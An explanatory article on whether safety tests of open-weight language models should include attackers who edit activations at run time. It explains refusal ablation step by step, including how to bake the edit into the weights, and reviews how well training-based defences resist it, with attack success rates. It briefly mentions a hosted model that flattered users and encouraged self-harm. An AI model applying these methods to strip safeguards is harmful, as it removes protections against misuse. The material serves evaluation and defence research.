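# Should safety evaluations of open-weight AI models assume attackers who edit activations at inference time?

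## Open-weight models and what a safety evaluation tests

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns during training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. When a developer keeps the weights private, users send text to the model and get text back through a website or a programming interface. People often call open-weight models "open source", but most releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

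Open weights let people run a model on their own machines without sending data to anyone, adapt it to their own work, and study its internals. They also put strong capabilities beyond the developer's control. In mid-2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured how far open-weight models trailed the best private ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On hacking tasks, the best open-weight models it tested matched private models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

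Some developers test a model for dangerous abilities and resistance to misuse before they publish it. How the model's internal computation works partly determines whether those tests should include an attacker who alters it while the model runs.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes an input, so they change with each prompt, while the weights stay the same.

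Today's language models are mostly transformers, a design that splits text into short pieces (tokens), turns each piece into a list of numbers (a vector), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the process in a way that researchers now widely use. Each layer takes the current vector as its input, computes something from it, and adds the result back. The running total is the residual stream. For a model with three layers, where x₀ is the starting vector and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are what the layers compute, the final vector is

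x₃ = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₁) + f₃(x₂)

with x₁ and x₂ standing for the totals after the first and second layers. (The formula leaves out one thing: some layers also bring in information from the vectors of other tokens.) In a small model the vector has hundreds of entries, in a large one up to tens of thousands. Whatever a layer adds stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it.

The sum makes the residual stream a convenient place to interfere, because changing x₁ also changes the inputs to both remaining layers. A customer of a hosted model cannot do this, because the computation happens on the developer's servers. Someone who has downloaded the weights runs the computation with their own code, so they can make an activation edit, which means stopping after any layer, reading the vector, altering it and continuing. The edit leaves the stored weights unchanged, so a person who compared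 the file with the official release would find no difference.

Researchers built many activation-editing tools to understand models and make them safer. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), covers steering (pushing activations in a chosen direction) as a safety application and malicious exploitation as one of the field's risks.

### Which protections survive a download

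Developers can build protections against misuse into a model's weights. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they can also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. A company that hosts the model can add protections outside the weights by screening prompts and answers, monitoring for abuse, and banning accounts.

Once a model's weights are released, the outer protections cannot stop a determined attacker. Monitoring and bans require control over access, which the developer gives up on release. A filter can ship with the weights, but it is a separate program that the user can leave off. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still recommends shipping such tools, because they prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated misusers and give other companies something to build into their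 products.

Protections built into a model are included when someone downloads it, but they may not survive an attack. Refusals can be removed by further training or by refusal ablation, an activation edit that removes the component most associated with refusing. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model is a sturdier protection because no edit can restore what the model never learned, although Tse and colleagues note that a user can still supply the missing information through documents or search tools.

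A developer that discovers a weakness in an open-weight model after release can do little about it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million monthly downloads when the paper was written. Even a hosting platform's cooperation may not help. The US telecommunications agency NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral, which released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no central party controls.

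A developer can slow a model's spread by halting downloads, or publish a safer replacement and hope that people switch. NTIA notes that large models tend to run in commercial data centres, where a takedown request is more likely to work than it is against a laptop. These remedies are partial because none of them removes copies from private machines.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to reassess their safeguards regularly, since new attacks keep appearing. Reassessment can lead to a repair if the model is hosted, but it can only reveal the weakness if the weights are already public. The test before an open-weight release therefore has to anticipate attacks that a hosting company could wait to address.

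### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is a description of the attacks a test is meant to cover. A usable one specifies who the attacker is, what access and budget they have, which techniques they use, and what they want.

The standard terms for an attacker's level of access come from computer security. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes black-box attackers, who can at most send queries and see the answers, from white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, including its training data. Gray-box attackers fall in between. Under a strict reading, most people who download an open-weight model are gray-box attackers, because developers seldom publish the training data. But editing activations requires only the weights and the ability to run them, so "white-box access" here means the ability to read and change a model's weights and activations.

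It is harder to specify who the attacker is and what budget they have. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. If testers give a model a hundred tries at a task instead of five, they are making an assumption about the attacker's time and money, whether or not they write it down. Zhang cites a profile that the RAND Corporation drew up for thieves of model weights, which describes a single person proficient in information security, with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment.

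Tse and colleagues sort those who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers. Ordinary users rely on published tricks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers can retrain or edit a model on a single machine, professional teams can do full retraining and system-level engineering, and well-resourced actors have means comparable to the developer's. Releasing the weights gives all four groups the same white-box access on the same day. Publication therefore settles the access part of the threat model, leaving only attackers' skill, technique, budget and motive open to argument.

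The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, but treats highly motivated attackers as a concern. Users who can't tamper with a model themselves can still benefit when others do. As Tse and colleagues observe, a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and share the result, and ordinary users can then download and run that version. The largest models have some protection because even running them takes substantial computing power. An attacker who edits activations avoids retraining the model but still needs enough computing power to run it.

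A threat model for activation edits might specify a skilled developer who holds the weights, edits activations while the model runs, has one server and a week, and wants answers the model would otherwise refuse to give. If the attacker instead wants the model to carry out a long, autonomous hacking operation, the evaluation also has to test whether the edited model stays competent over many steps.

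### Capability evaluations and safeguard evaluations

The term "safety evaluation" covers two kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when it is not refusing or holding back, and a safeguard evaluation measures how hard it is to get past the model's protections.

The UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests show how capability evaluations differ from safeguard evaluations. Its testers gave DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, 70 short tasks. The model occasionally refused, mainly on reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions), and the testers got round this by repeating the refused tasks a few times. They were evaluating capability, so the refusals were only an obstacle to measuring the model's skill. In a safeguard evaluation, the main finding would have been that repeating a request was enough to get past the refusals.

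An activation edit would probably have added little to that capability score, because refusals hardly lowered it. When a model refuses firmly, testers need a way past the refusals, such as an activation edit or retraining, or the score will understate what the model can do. To measure capability, testers therefore need to establish whether an edit reveals any skill that their other methods miss.

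The result of a safeguard evaluation depends directly on which attacks the testers try. A protection that withstands a thousand prompts may still fail at once against an edit. If the assumed attacker has white-box access and the testers use only prompts, they have not measured how well the protection works against that attacker. Testers have little settled practice to follow. Even for biological misuse, where developers have done a lot of work, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective.

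Neither ordinary prompting nor simulated tampering can prove a model safe. Tse and colleagues write that prompting gives only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, and that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds". The second claim is somewhat overstated, because a tampering test shows only what the attacks in it achieved, and a better attack might achieve more.

### Three meanings of "assume"

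The claim that evaluations should assume activation edits could mean that testers should make such edits and report the results. It could also mean that developers should include the results in their risk estimates, or that release should depend on the results, so that a bad enough outcome keeps the weights private or restricts who gets them.

Testing against attackers who edit activations is the smallest commitment an evaluator can make. NIST analyses white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system performs in the worst case and whether its defences work. That reason holds even if such attackers are rare.

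An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests with which the model complied, not the probability of harm. To estimate that probability, a developer also has to judge who would use the edit, whether the answers would be any good, and how much the release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible (its marginal risk).

Making release depend on the result also requires a threshold, and it is easy to measure the wrong thing. Anyone who holds the weights can often undo refusal training easily. A rule that blocked release whenever an edit removed a model's refusals could therefore block many open-weight models, including ones without dangerous knowledge. A workable rule would have to be based on what the model can do once its refusals are removed.

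Current guidance addresses activation edits unevenly. For testing, Tse and colleagues include "latent activation changes" among the tampering attacks that developers should simulate, and they want worst-case analysis of safeguards to cover steering, model editing and pruning (deleting parts of the network) as well as further training. For the risk that remains after mitigation, they ask mainly whether safety training survives further training, and they call for capability evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning (further training by an attacker) as a necessary step. Their condition for full release covers modified versions of the model, but their examples are "uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned variants". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that people can tamper with open models arbitrarily, but it specifies only malicious fine-tuning for worst-case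 assessment.

Casper and colleagues and Tse and colleagues argue that a full assessment must cover steering and other edits as well as fine-tuning. Testing fine-tuning alone would work just as well in practice if a fine-tuned model were always at least as dangerous as one with edited activations, but not if some safeguard withstood fine-tuning and failed under an edit.

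## How activations are read and edited while a model runs

Most published activation edits take only a line or two of vector arithmetic. The arithmetic relies on the common hypothesis that language models represent many concepts as directions in the space of their activations. A direction is a fixed list of numbers, with one for each entry in the residual-stream vector. The further an activation extends along a direction, the more strongly the model is representing the corresponding concept.

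### Reading a direction

To find a direction for refusal, researchers run a model on harmful requests, which it mostly refuses, and on harmless ones, which it mostly answers. They record the activations h, average them within each group, and subtract:

r = (average h on harmful requests) − (average h on harmless requests)

Whatever the two groups share, such as ordinary grammar and the chat format, largely cancels out. Researchers then rescale r to length one. They measure how much of r a new activation h contains by computing rᵀh, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A higher result means h is further towards the harmful group, and taking this measurement doesn't change the model's answer.

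### Adding and removing

The simplest edit adds a multiple of some direction v:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the edit. If v is the refusal direction, a positive α pushes the model towards refusing and a negative α pushes it away. Every activation shifts by the same amount, whatever its original value.

Removal takes out only what is there:

h′ = h − r(rᵀh)

Suppose a residual stream had just two entries, with h = (2, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8). The component of h along r is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2r, which is (1.2, 1.6), gives h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The component of h′ along r is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

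Subtracting a fixed 2r would have had the same effect on that particular h, but not on h = (1, 0), whose component along r is only 0.6. Removing that component gives (0.64, −0.48), which again has a component of zero along r. Subtracting 2r overshoots and gives (−0.2, −1.6), which has a component of −1.4.

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a later layer can write the component back after an edit has removed it. The standard form of refusal ablation therefore repeats the removal after every addition to the stream. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with adjustable strength, h′ = h − αr(rᵀh), where α = 1 removes the component completely and a smaller α only weakens it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still uses the same basic formulas for the difference of averages, the addition and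 the removal.

### The single-direction result

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues linked this arithmetic to refusal. They tested 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and computed one direction for each. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and removing the direction sharply reduced the refusals. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three physical benefits of yoga, responding that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

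Removing the direction showed that the refusals depended on it, and adding it showed that it is enough to produce a refusal. Together, these results are much stronger evidence of causation than a correlation between refusals and some pattern in the activations would be. Removal also disturbed the models' ordinary text prediction less than adding or subtracting a fixed vector did.

Arditi and colleagues described their paper as more of an existence proof than a study of the best way to find a refusal direction, and warned that the result might not hold for untested models, especially larger ones. They also said that "refusal direction" was a functional label, and that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger".

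### How many directions?

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, and directions drawn from these cones generally controlled refusal. A cone here is the set of all non-negative combinations of a few mutually perpendicular directions.

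Five perpendicular directions could still all control the same mechanism. Later layers mix everything they receive, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction could weaken a perpendicular one in later layers. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if removing either left the reading of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions that controlled refusal came close enough to meeting this test that the researchers concluded refusal involves more than one mechanism. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together suppressed more refusals. Removing four worked better than removing the single averaged direction, and removing additional ones had little further effect.

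Larger models may support cones with more dimensions. This was true within the Qwen 2.5 family, and a comparison of four models in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) also suggests it. The evidence is thin, but if the trend is real, a test that removes one direction will understate the weakness of large models more than that of small ones.

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Adding any of them still raised refusals in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly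 affected how the model phrased the refusals. But removing the safety direction left the models refusing roughly 30 to 50% of the requests in the non-safety categories, while removing a direction averaged over all 11 categories suppressed refusals broadly.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a similar mixture of shared and separate parts when they compared safety refusals with refusals due to lack of knowledge. They used 213 matched sets of prompts on six models. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most.

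For misuse testing, these findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that a single leading component captured more of the variation in refusals of harmful requests than in mistaken refusals of harmless ones. One direction is a good but incomplete approximation of refusals of harmful requests. If removing it doesn't stop a model from refusing them, an edit along several directions might still succeed.

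### Is refusal the same thing as recognising harm?

Averaging over harmful and harmless requests can't show whether the direction r tracks harmfulness or refusal, because nearly every harmful request in the comparison is also refused. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by examining harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the full prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the instruction, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

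Zhao and colleagues then tested cause and effect by editing the model's activations while asking it whether harmless instructions could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from no to yes. When they pushed along the refusal direction instead, its answer generally stayed no, although the same push makes a model refuse when it is given only the instruction.

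Other models show a similar split between the harm signal and refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that in a multilingual model, the change in activations that accompanies a refusal is almost perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that when the refusal component is disabled, even a very large boost to the harm signal does not restore refusals.

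Some evidence suggests that harm and refusal are not cleanly separate. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) varied harmfulness and alarming vocabulary independently in requests to a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model refused 59% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, against 8% of plainly worded ones, and these mistakes accounted for most of the apparent gap between harm and refusal. Otherwise refusal followed harm closely. This is a reason for caution about studies that rely on correlations, but it comes from one small model and does not explain the experiment in which Zhao and colleagues changed a model's answers.

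*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) suggests one way these results fit together. In OLMo-3, a model with 7 billion parameters, refusal depended on a narrow harm signal and not on most of the moral content the model used to judge right and wrong. Ablating refusal left the model's moral judgments almost unchanged. So a model may detect harm and refuse partly on that basis, while the refusal itself is in a separate component that someone can remove. But refusal in Llama 3.1 8B drew on broader moral content, and in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b the model's own written reasoning could change whether it refused.

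If a model still recognizes harm after the edit, a developer could use that signal to flag harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector and found that the harm signal barely changed even after malicious fine-tuning. This helps a company that hosts the model, but someone running an open-weight model can leave the detector off, like any other filter. *HARC* (2026) instead trains the harmfulness and refusal directions to work together, which puts the protection inside the weights.

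### Edits found by optimisation

An attacker can also find an edit without averaging anything. They choose the kind of answer they want and have a computer search for the change in the activations that makes it most likely:

h′ = h + δ

The search sets every entry of δ, so δ need not correspond to refusal, harm or any other concept a researcher could name.

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) edited embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, and left the weights frozen. An attacker who edits embeddings can use vectors that no text produces, whereas someone typing a prompt is limited to the fixed vectors of the model's tokens. They searched for perturbations suited to one request and for universal ones that worked across many. In their tests, the method required less compute than fine-tuning a model to stop refusing.

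Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested perturbations of embeddings and of hidden states, the activations at a later layer. They limited the size of the perturbations and used only universal ones, which have to work on every question. Evaluators have good reason to use universal perturbations too, because a perturbation tuned to a single question can force a particular answer whether or not the model has the relevant knowledge. The score would then measure the attacker's search instead of the model's ability. A universal perturbation is much less able to force answers in this way.

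Averaging and optimisation also combine. Wollschläger and colleagues found their directions by search and then removed them with the ordinary formula.

### When a run-time edit equals a weight edit

Refusal ablation at run time can have exactly the same effect as a permanent change to the weights. The reason lies in how a layer writes to the residual stream. It multiplies a matrix of weights W by some intermediate vector t and adds the result:

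h_after = h_before + Wt

Removing r from the total gives

h′ = [h_before − r(rᵀh_before)] + [W − r(rᵀW)]t

If the person running the model has already removed r after every earlier addition, h_before has no component along r, and the first bracket is simply h_before. That leaves

h′ = h_before + W′t, where W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

So an attacker can replace W with W′ once, save the file, and run the model without editing its activations. The attacker must change every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the embedding matrix, and any constants the layers add. The altered model then computes the same activations on every input as the original model with the run-time edit, apart from rounding.

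In the two-entry example, editing the activation and editing the weights give the same result. The activation starts at (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r, and a layer adds (1, 0). The total, (1.8, −0.6), has a component of 0.6 along r, and removing it gives (1.44, −1.08). The weight edit removes the component from the layer's contribution before it is added, changing (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48). Adding this to (0.8, −0.6) also gives (1.44, −1.08).

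Arditi and colleagues, who published this proof, point out that their results for the run-time edit therefore hold exactly for the weight edit. Researchers use "abliteration", the informal name for refusal ablation, for both edits. Agnihotri and colleagues use it for an attacker who edits activations without changing the weights on disk, whereas Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, use it for the permanent weight edit.

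Other activation edits convert less neatly into weight changes. An attacker who adds the same vector at every token can store it as a constant in the layer's output. Removing the component along r at only one layer doesn't meet the proof's condition, because earlier layers have already added components along r. No single altered matrix can reproduce in this way a perturbation tuned to one request, or an edit that someone switches on for only some requests.

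Because of this overlap, a policy that covers only one kind of tampering leaves a gap. If it covers only changes to stored weights, an attacker can get the same answers from the official file by doing the subtraction at run time. A policy limited to inference-time edits misses the saved version, which other people can download and run with ordinary software. The Singapore Consensus mentions only malicious fine-tuning for worst-case assessment, which, read literally, covers neither method, since refusal ablation involves no further training.

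Che and colleagues avoid the gap by defining model tampering as changes to activations or weights. This need not double the testing, because where an activation edit is equivalent to a weight edit, a developer can test one and report the result for both. The two forms differ mainly in how they spread. A rule against publishing modified models could cover a saved file of edited weights, but not an activation edit made privately at run time.

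### The access an edit requires

Editing activations requires the weights and the means to run them. Finding a direction by averaging requires only ordinary runs of the model. Finding one by optimisation also requires gradients, which measure how a small change in the activations would alter the output. Anyone who has the weights can compute them.

Users of an ordinary hosted interface lack this access because they only exchange text with the company's servers. Some companies also sell fine-tuning, which lets customers change a hosted model's weights by supplying training examples. Che and colleagues cite fine-tuning services and leaked weights as reasons to run tampering tests on models that are not openly released.

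Attackers who can only send prompts can still influence a model's activations, because the activations depend on the prompt. Arditi and colleagues appended an optimised string of text to harmful requests in a small Qwen model, which reduced the activations' component along the refusal direction to about the level for harmless requests. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised similar strings to suppress one of their independent directions and got past the model's refusals 36% of the time. An attacker limited to prompts has to find text that changes the activations in the right way, whereas someone with the weights can set the component to zero directly. Wollschläger and colleagues needed the weights to find their strings, and Arditi and colleagues note that it is unclear how well prompts optimised on open-weight models carry over to hosted ones.

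## How well refusals survive activation edits

Refusal training alone gives little protection against someone who removes the refusal direction. Before adding any defence, Brugere and colleagues attacked eight chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 (safe) to 1 (fully harmful). Simply removing this direction produced an average score of 0.46. An automated search for the most effective version of the edit raised the average to 0.82 but took 4 to 21 times as long.

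Researchers have tried to use extra training to help refusals withstand fine-tuning and, more recently, refusal ablation. Some of these defences work much better than others. Their measured success also depends on which attacks the testers ran, how many attempts they allowed and how they scored the answers.

### A large test with only one activation edit

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened. The study measured harm with StrongREJECT, a benchmark in which a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 1 on whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is.

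Hossain and colleagues used an automated search to try 40 combinations of settings for each fine-tuning attack on each model. They then kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. For every model, at least one attack raised the average harm score above 0.74.

This result is mainly evidence about fine-tuning, because eight of the nine attacks retrain the model. Two of those eight use harmless data to imitate a developer who accidentally weakens the safeguards. The attack that scored highest on 14 of the 21 models fine-tunes on harmful examples that contain a jailbreak prompt (wording that gets a model to drop its refusals).

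Only the ninth attack, which optimises embeddings, acts at run time. It raised harm comparatively little in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but Hossain and colleagues tested only one configuration, taken from earlier work, because each run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack. The result therefore does not show that activation edits in general are weak. Schwinn and colleagues had found that embedding attacks needed less compute than fine-tuning in their own tests, so the amount needed evidently varies with the set-up.

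Hossain and colleagues discuss refusal ablation as a kind of tampering but do not include it among the nine attacks. This omission matters most for ReFAT, one of the five hardened models, because its developers trained it to keep refusing after refusal ablation. Under the malicious attacks, ReFAT refused only about a tenth of harmful requests, roughly the same share as the undefended model.

### Safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning

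In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used refusal ablation on models with two well-known safeguards, TAR and SEAM. For both, the developer gives the model extra training before release.

At each training step, TAR simulates an attack by fine-tuning the current model on harmful data. It then measures how harmful the resulting model is and adjusts the original weights to make the simulated attack less effective.

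SEAM is designed so that fine-tuning a model towards harm also damages its general ability. Fine-tuning moves a model's weights along a gradient, the direction that most improves the answers it is training on. SEAM trains the model so that the gradient for harmful answers points away from the gradient for ordinary ones. An attacker who improves the harmful answers then makes the ordinary ones worse.

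Kuo and colleagues applied each safeguard to Llama 3.1 8B and then removed the refusal direction from one layer at a time, at three strengths, which gave 96 edited versions of each safeguarded model. They wrote the edits into the weights instead of applying them during inference. They counted an attack on a request as successful if a judge model flagged the answer from any of the 96 versions as harmful. The table shows attack success rates before and after the edits on three sets of harmful requests.

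| Model | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added safeguard | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |

SEAM made the model refuse more often before refusal ablation but offered little protection afterwards. A likely reason is that SEAM relies on gradient updates during an attacker's training to damage the model's general ability, and refusal ablation involves no training.

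TAR held up better, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. On BeaverTails, both relevant tables show attack success against TAR rising from 5% to 26%. For the same search, one table gives 62% on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench, while the other gives 68% and 77%. The 33% cannot come from the same run as the second table, where 20 randomly chosen versions already succeeded on 66% of HarmBench requests, because adding the other 76 versions could not lower that number. The 77% is at least consistent with the figures around it, but only the BeaverTails result is safe to rely on.

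The success rate against SEAM on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters appears as 23%, 38% and 43% in different tables, so differences of 10 or 20 points between safeguards in this paper may mean little. The jump from 2% to 73% is far too large for this variation to explain.

TAR's resistance also did not carry over to every model. On a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, refusal ablation succeeded on 76% of BeaverTails requests with TAR, compared with 93% without it.

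Kuo and colleagues also tried prefilling, which requires no activation edit. The attacker writes the first few words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Prefilling had little effect on the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but on a small Qwen model with SEAM it raised the success rate from 1% to 34%, while refusal ablation reached only 16%. Combining the two attacks can be more effective than using either alone. Against SEAM on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, prefilling succeeded on 20% of requests, ablation on 41%, and the combination on 80%. An evaluator who tested the attacks only separately would have underestimated the highest success rate by about half.

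*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, gives further evidence that resistance to fine-tuning does not carry over to other attacks. The researchers tested three models: Qwen3.5 9B; a small model whose developers built safety into its initial training; and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard like SEAM's. They attacked each model with refusal ablation, and also with a malicious system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) combined with prefilling. Harmful responses rose substantially. The researchers recommend that developers test models against attacks through prompts, activations and weights before release.

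### How many attempts an attacker gets

The 73% for SEAM counts a request as a success if any of 96 edited models answered it. The success rate is very different when attackers try fewer of these models. Kuo and colleagues calculated it for attackers who choose the models at random and for attackers who pick the ones that worked best on a separate set of requests.

| Versions tried | Chosen at random | Chosen on other requests |
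|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 58% |
| 5 | 16% | 69% |
| 10 | 26% | 70% |
| 20 | 39% | 72% |
| All 96 | 73% | 73% |

The 4% applies to an attacker who edits a random layer at a random strength and never checks whether the edit worked. Few attackers who can edit a model would skip that check. Since the 96 versions average 4% and one reaches 58%, only a handful work well, and an attacker can find them by trying all 96 on a few sample requests.

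The 58% figure is the most useful for judging a release. It applies to an attacker who searches once, saves the best version of the model and uses it for everything, or shares it with people who couldn't have made it themselves. The 73% figure applies to an attacker who keeps 96 models and reads up to 96 answers to each request. That is possible, but the attacker must be able to recognise a good answer among many bad ones, and someone who can do that needs the model's help less.

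Testing only one version of the attack can also make SEAM look more effective than it is. On HarmBench, the version that did best on other requests succeeded on 8% of the test requests, while the best five together succeeded on 90%.

Allowing many attempts magnifies any mistakes the judge makes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 96 safe answers is 1 − 0.99⁹⁶, or about 62%. Real mistakes tend to cluster on the same requests, so the true inflation would be smaller, but a best-of-96 score still requires a far more accurate judge than a single-attempt score. The 58% does not have this problem because it is based on one answer per request.

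Brugere and colleagues gave their attackers a slightly unrealistic advantage. For most of the edits, they chose which layer to edit by trying candidates on 40 prompts from the same set they later used to measure harm. A real attacker would rarely know the test questions, but it is better for a safety evaluation to overestimate attackers than to underestimate them.

### Defences designed against refusal ablation

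SEAM was designed to resist a different attack, so its failure doesn't show that activation edits will always defeat refusals. Several newer methods are designed to resist refusal ablation specifically. Some train the model to keep refusing when the refusal direction is missing, and others make the direction harder to find.

Brugere and colleagues compared seven defences, including their own, on the eight models under five attacks. Four of the attacks remove refusal by editing the weights, and the fifth is prefilling. They retrained every defence themselves, three times for each model, and scored harm with a version of the StrongREJECT judge. The table gives average harm scores for the undefended models and five of the defences.

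| Defence | Plain refusal ablation | Automated search | Average of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| ReFAT | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| ART | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| LAT | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| AMRA | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

#### ReFAT

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) simulates refusal ablation during training so that the model learns to refuse without the component that ablation removes. It was tested on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, against refusal ablation and four kinds of jailbreak prompt.

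In the comparison by Brugere and colleagues, ReFAT did worse on average than no defence. On Qwen 2.5 7B, it lowered harm under plain refusal ablation from 0.80 to 0.73 but raised harm under prefilling from 0.10 to 0.53. Training a model against one edit may make it slightly more resistant to that edit but less resistant to other attacks.

The comparison may also be unfair to ReFAT, because Brugere and colleagues trained it with the published default settings on models that ReFAT's developers had not used. When they searched for better settings on Qwen 2.5 7B, most of the defences they tuned improved, some by a lot. Hossain and colleagues used the weights that ReFAT's developers had published, but did not run refusal ablation. Neither study therefore shows how well the published ReFAT model resists refusal ablation, the attack it was meant to resist.

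#### Extended refusal

Extended refusal spreads the refusal over many token positions so that it depends less on any one of them. The published evidence for it is narrow. In their survey of earlier work, Brugere and colleagues report that its developers tested it on three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, against a single attack, and did not compare it with any other defence. Brugere and colleagues did not include it in their own comparison, so the evidence for it comes only from its developers.

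#### Abliteration-resistant tuning

Kuo and colleagues proposed abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) to supplement other safeguards. During training, ART finds the layer where refusal ablation would do the most damage, makes the edit on a copy of the model, and measures how readily the copy produces harmful answers. It then adjusts the original weights to make the edited copy worse at producing them. A second part of the training preserves the model's normal behaviour.

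On a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, ART reduced the success rate of refusal ablation on BeaverTails from 93% to 49%. Adding ART reduced the rate from 80% to 64% when the model already had SEAM, and from 76% to 55% when it had TAR. Prefilling alone stopped working almost entirely. In their abstract, Kuo and colleagues report a smaller general reduction of 10 to 20%.

In the best of these cases, the model still answered half of the requests. Kuo and colleagues attribute this to knowledge that stays in the model after training has suppressed its harmful answers, and they expect that robust protection will require removing that knowledge. Brugere and colleagues tested ART without another safeguard underneath and also found a partial benefit.

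#### INSEP

INSEP, the defence that Brugere and colleagues developed, attacks the estimate instead of rehearsing the edit. The difference of averages that attackers use to find the refusal direction r is of little use if harmful and harmless requests overlap along r. INSEP measures the overlap with the reading p = rᵀh for each request:

separability = (average p on harmful − average p on harmless)² / (variance of p on harmful + variance of p on harmless)

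A large value means the two groups are far apart relative to the spread within each. INSEP trains the model to lower this value, recomputing r at every step as an attacker would. The training concentrates on the requests that are still easiest to tell apart. Other parts of the training keep the model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, because a model could also lower the value by losing the ability to refuse.

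As intended, the training reduced the squared distance between the two averages, from 5.06 to 0.05 in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Before training, a random harmful request had a higher reading along r than a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. After training, that fell to 48.8%, which is close to chance.

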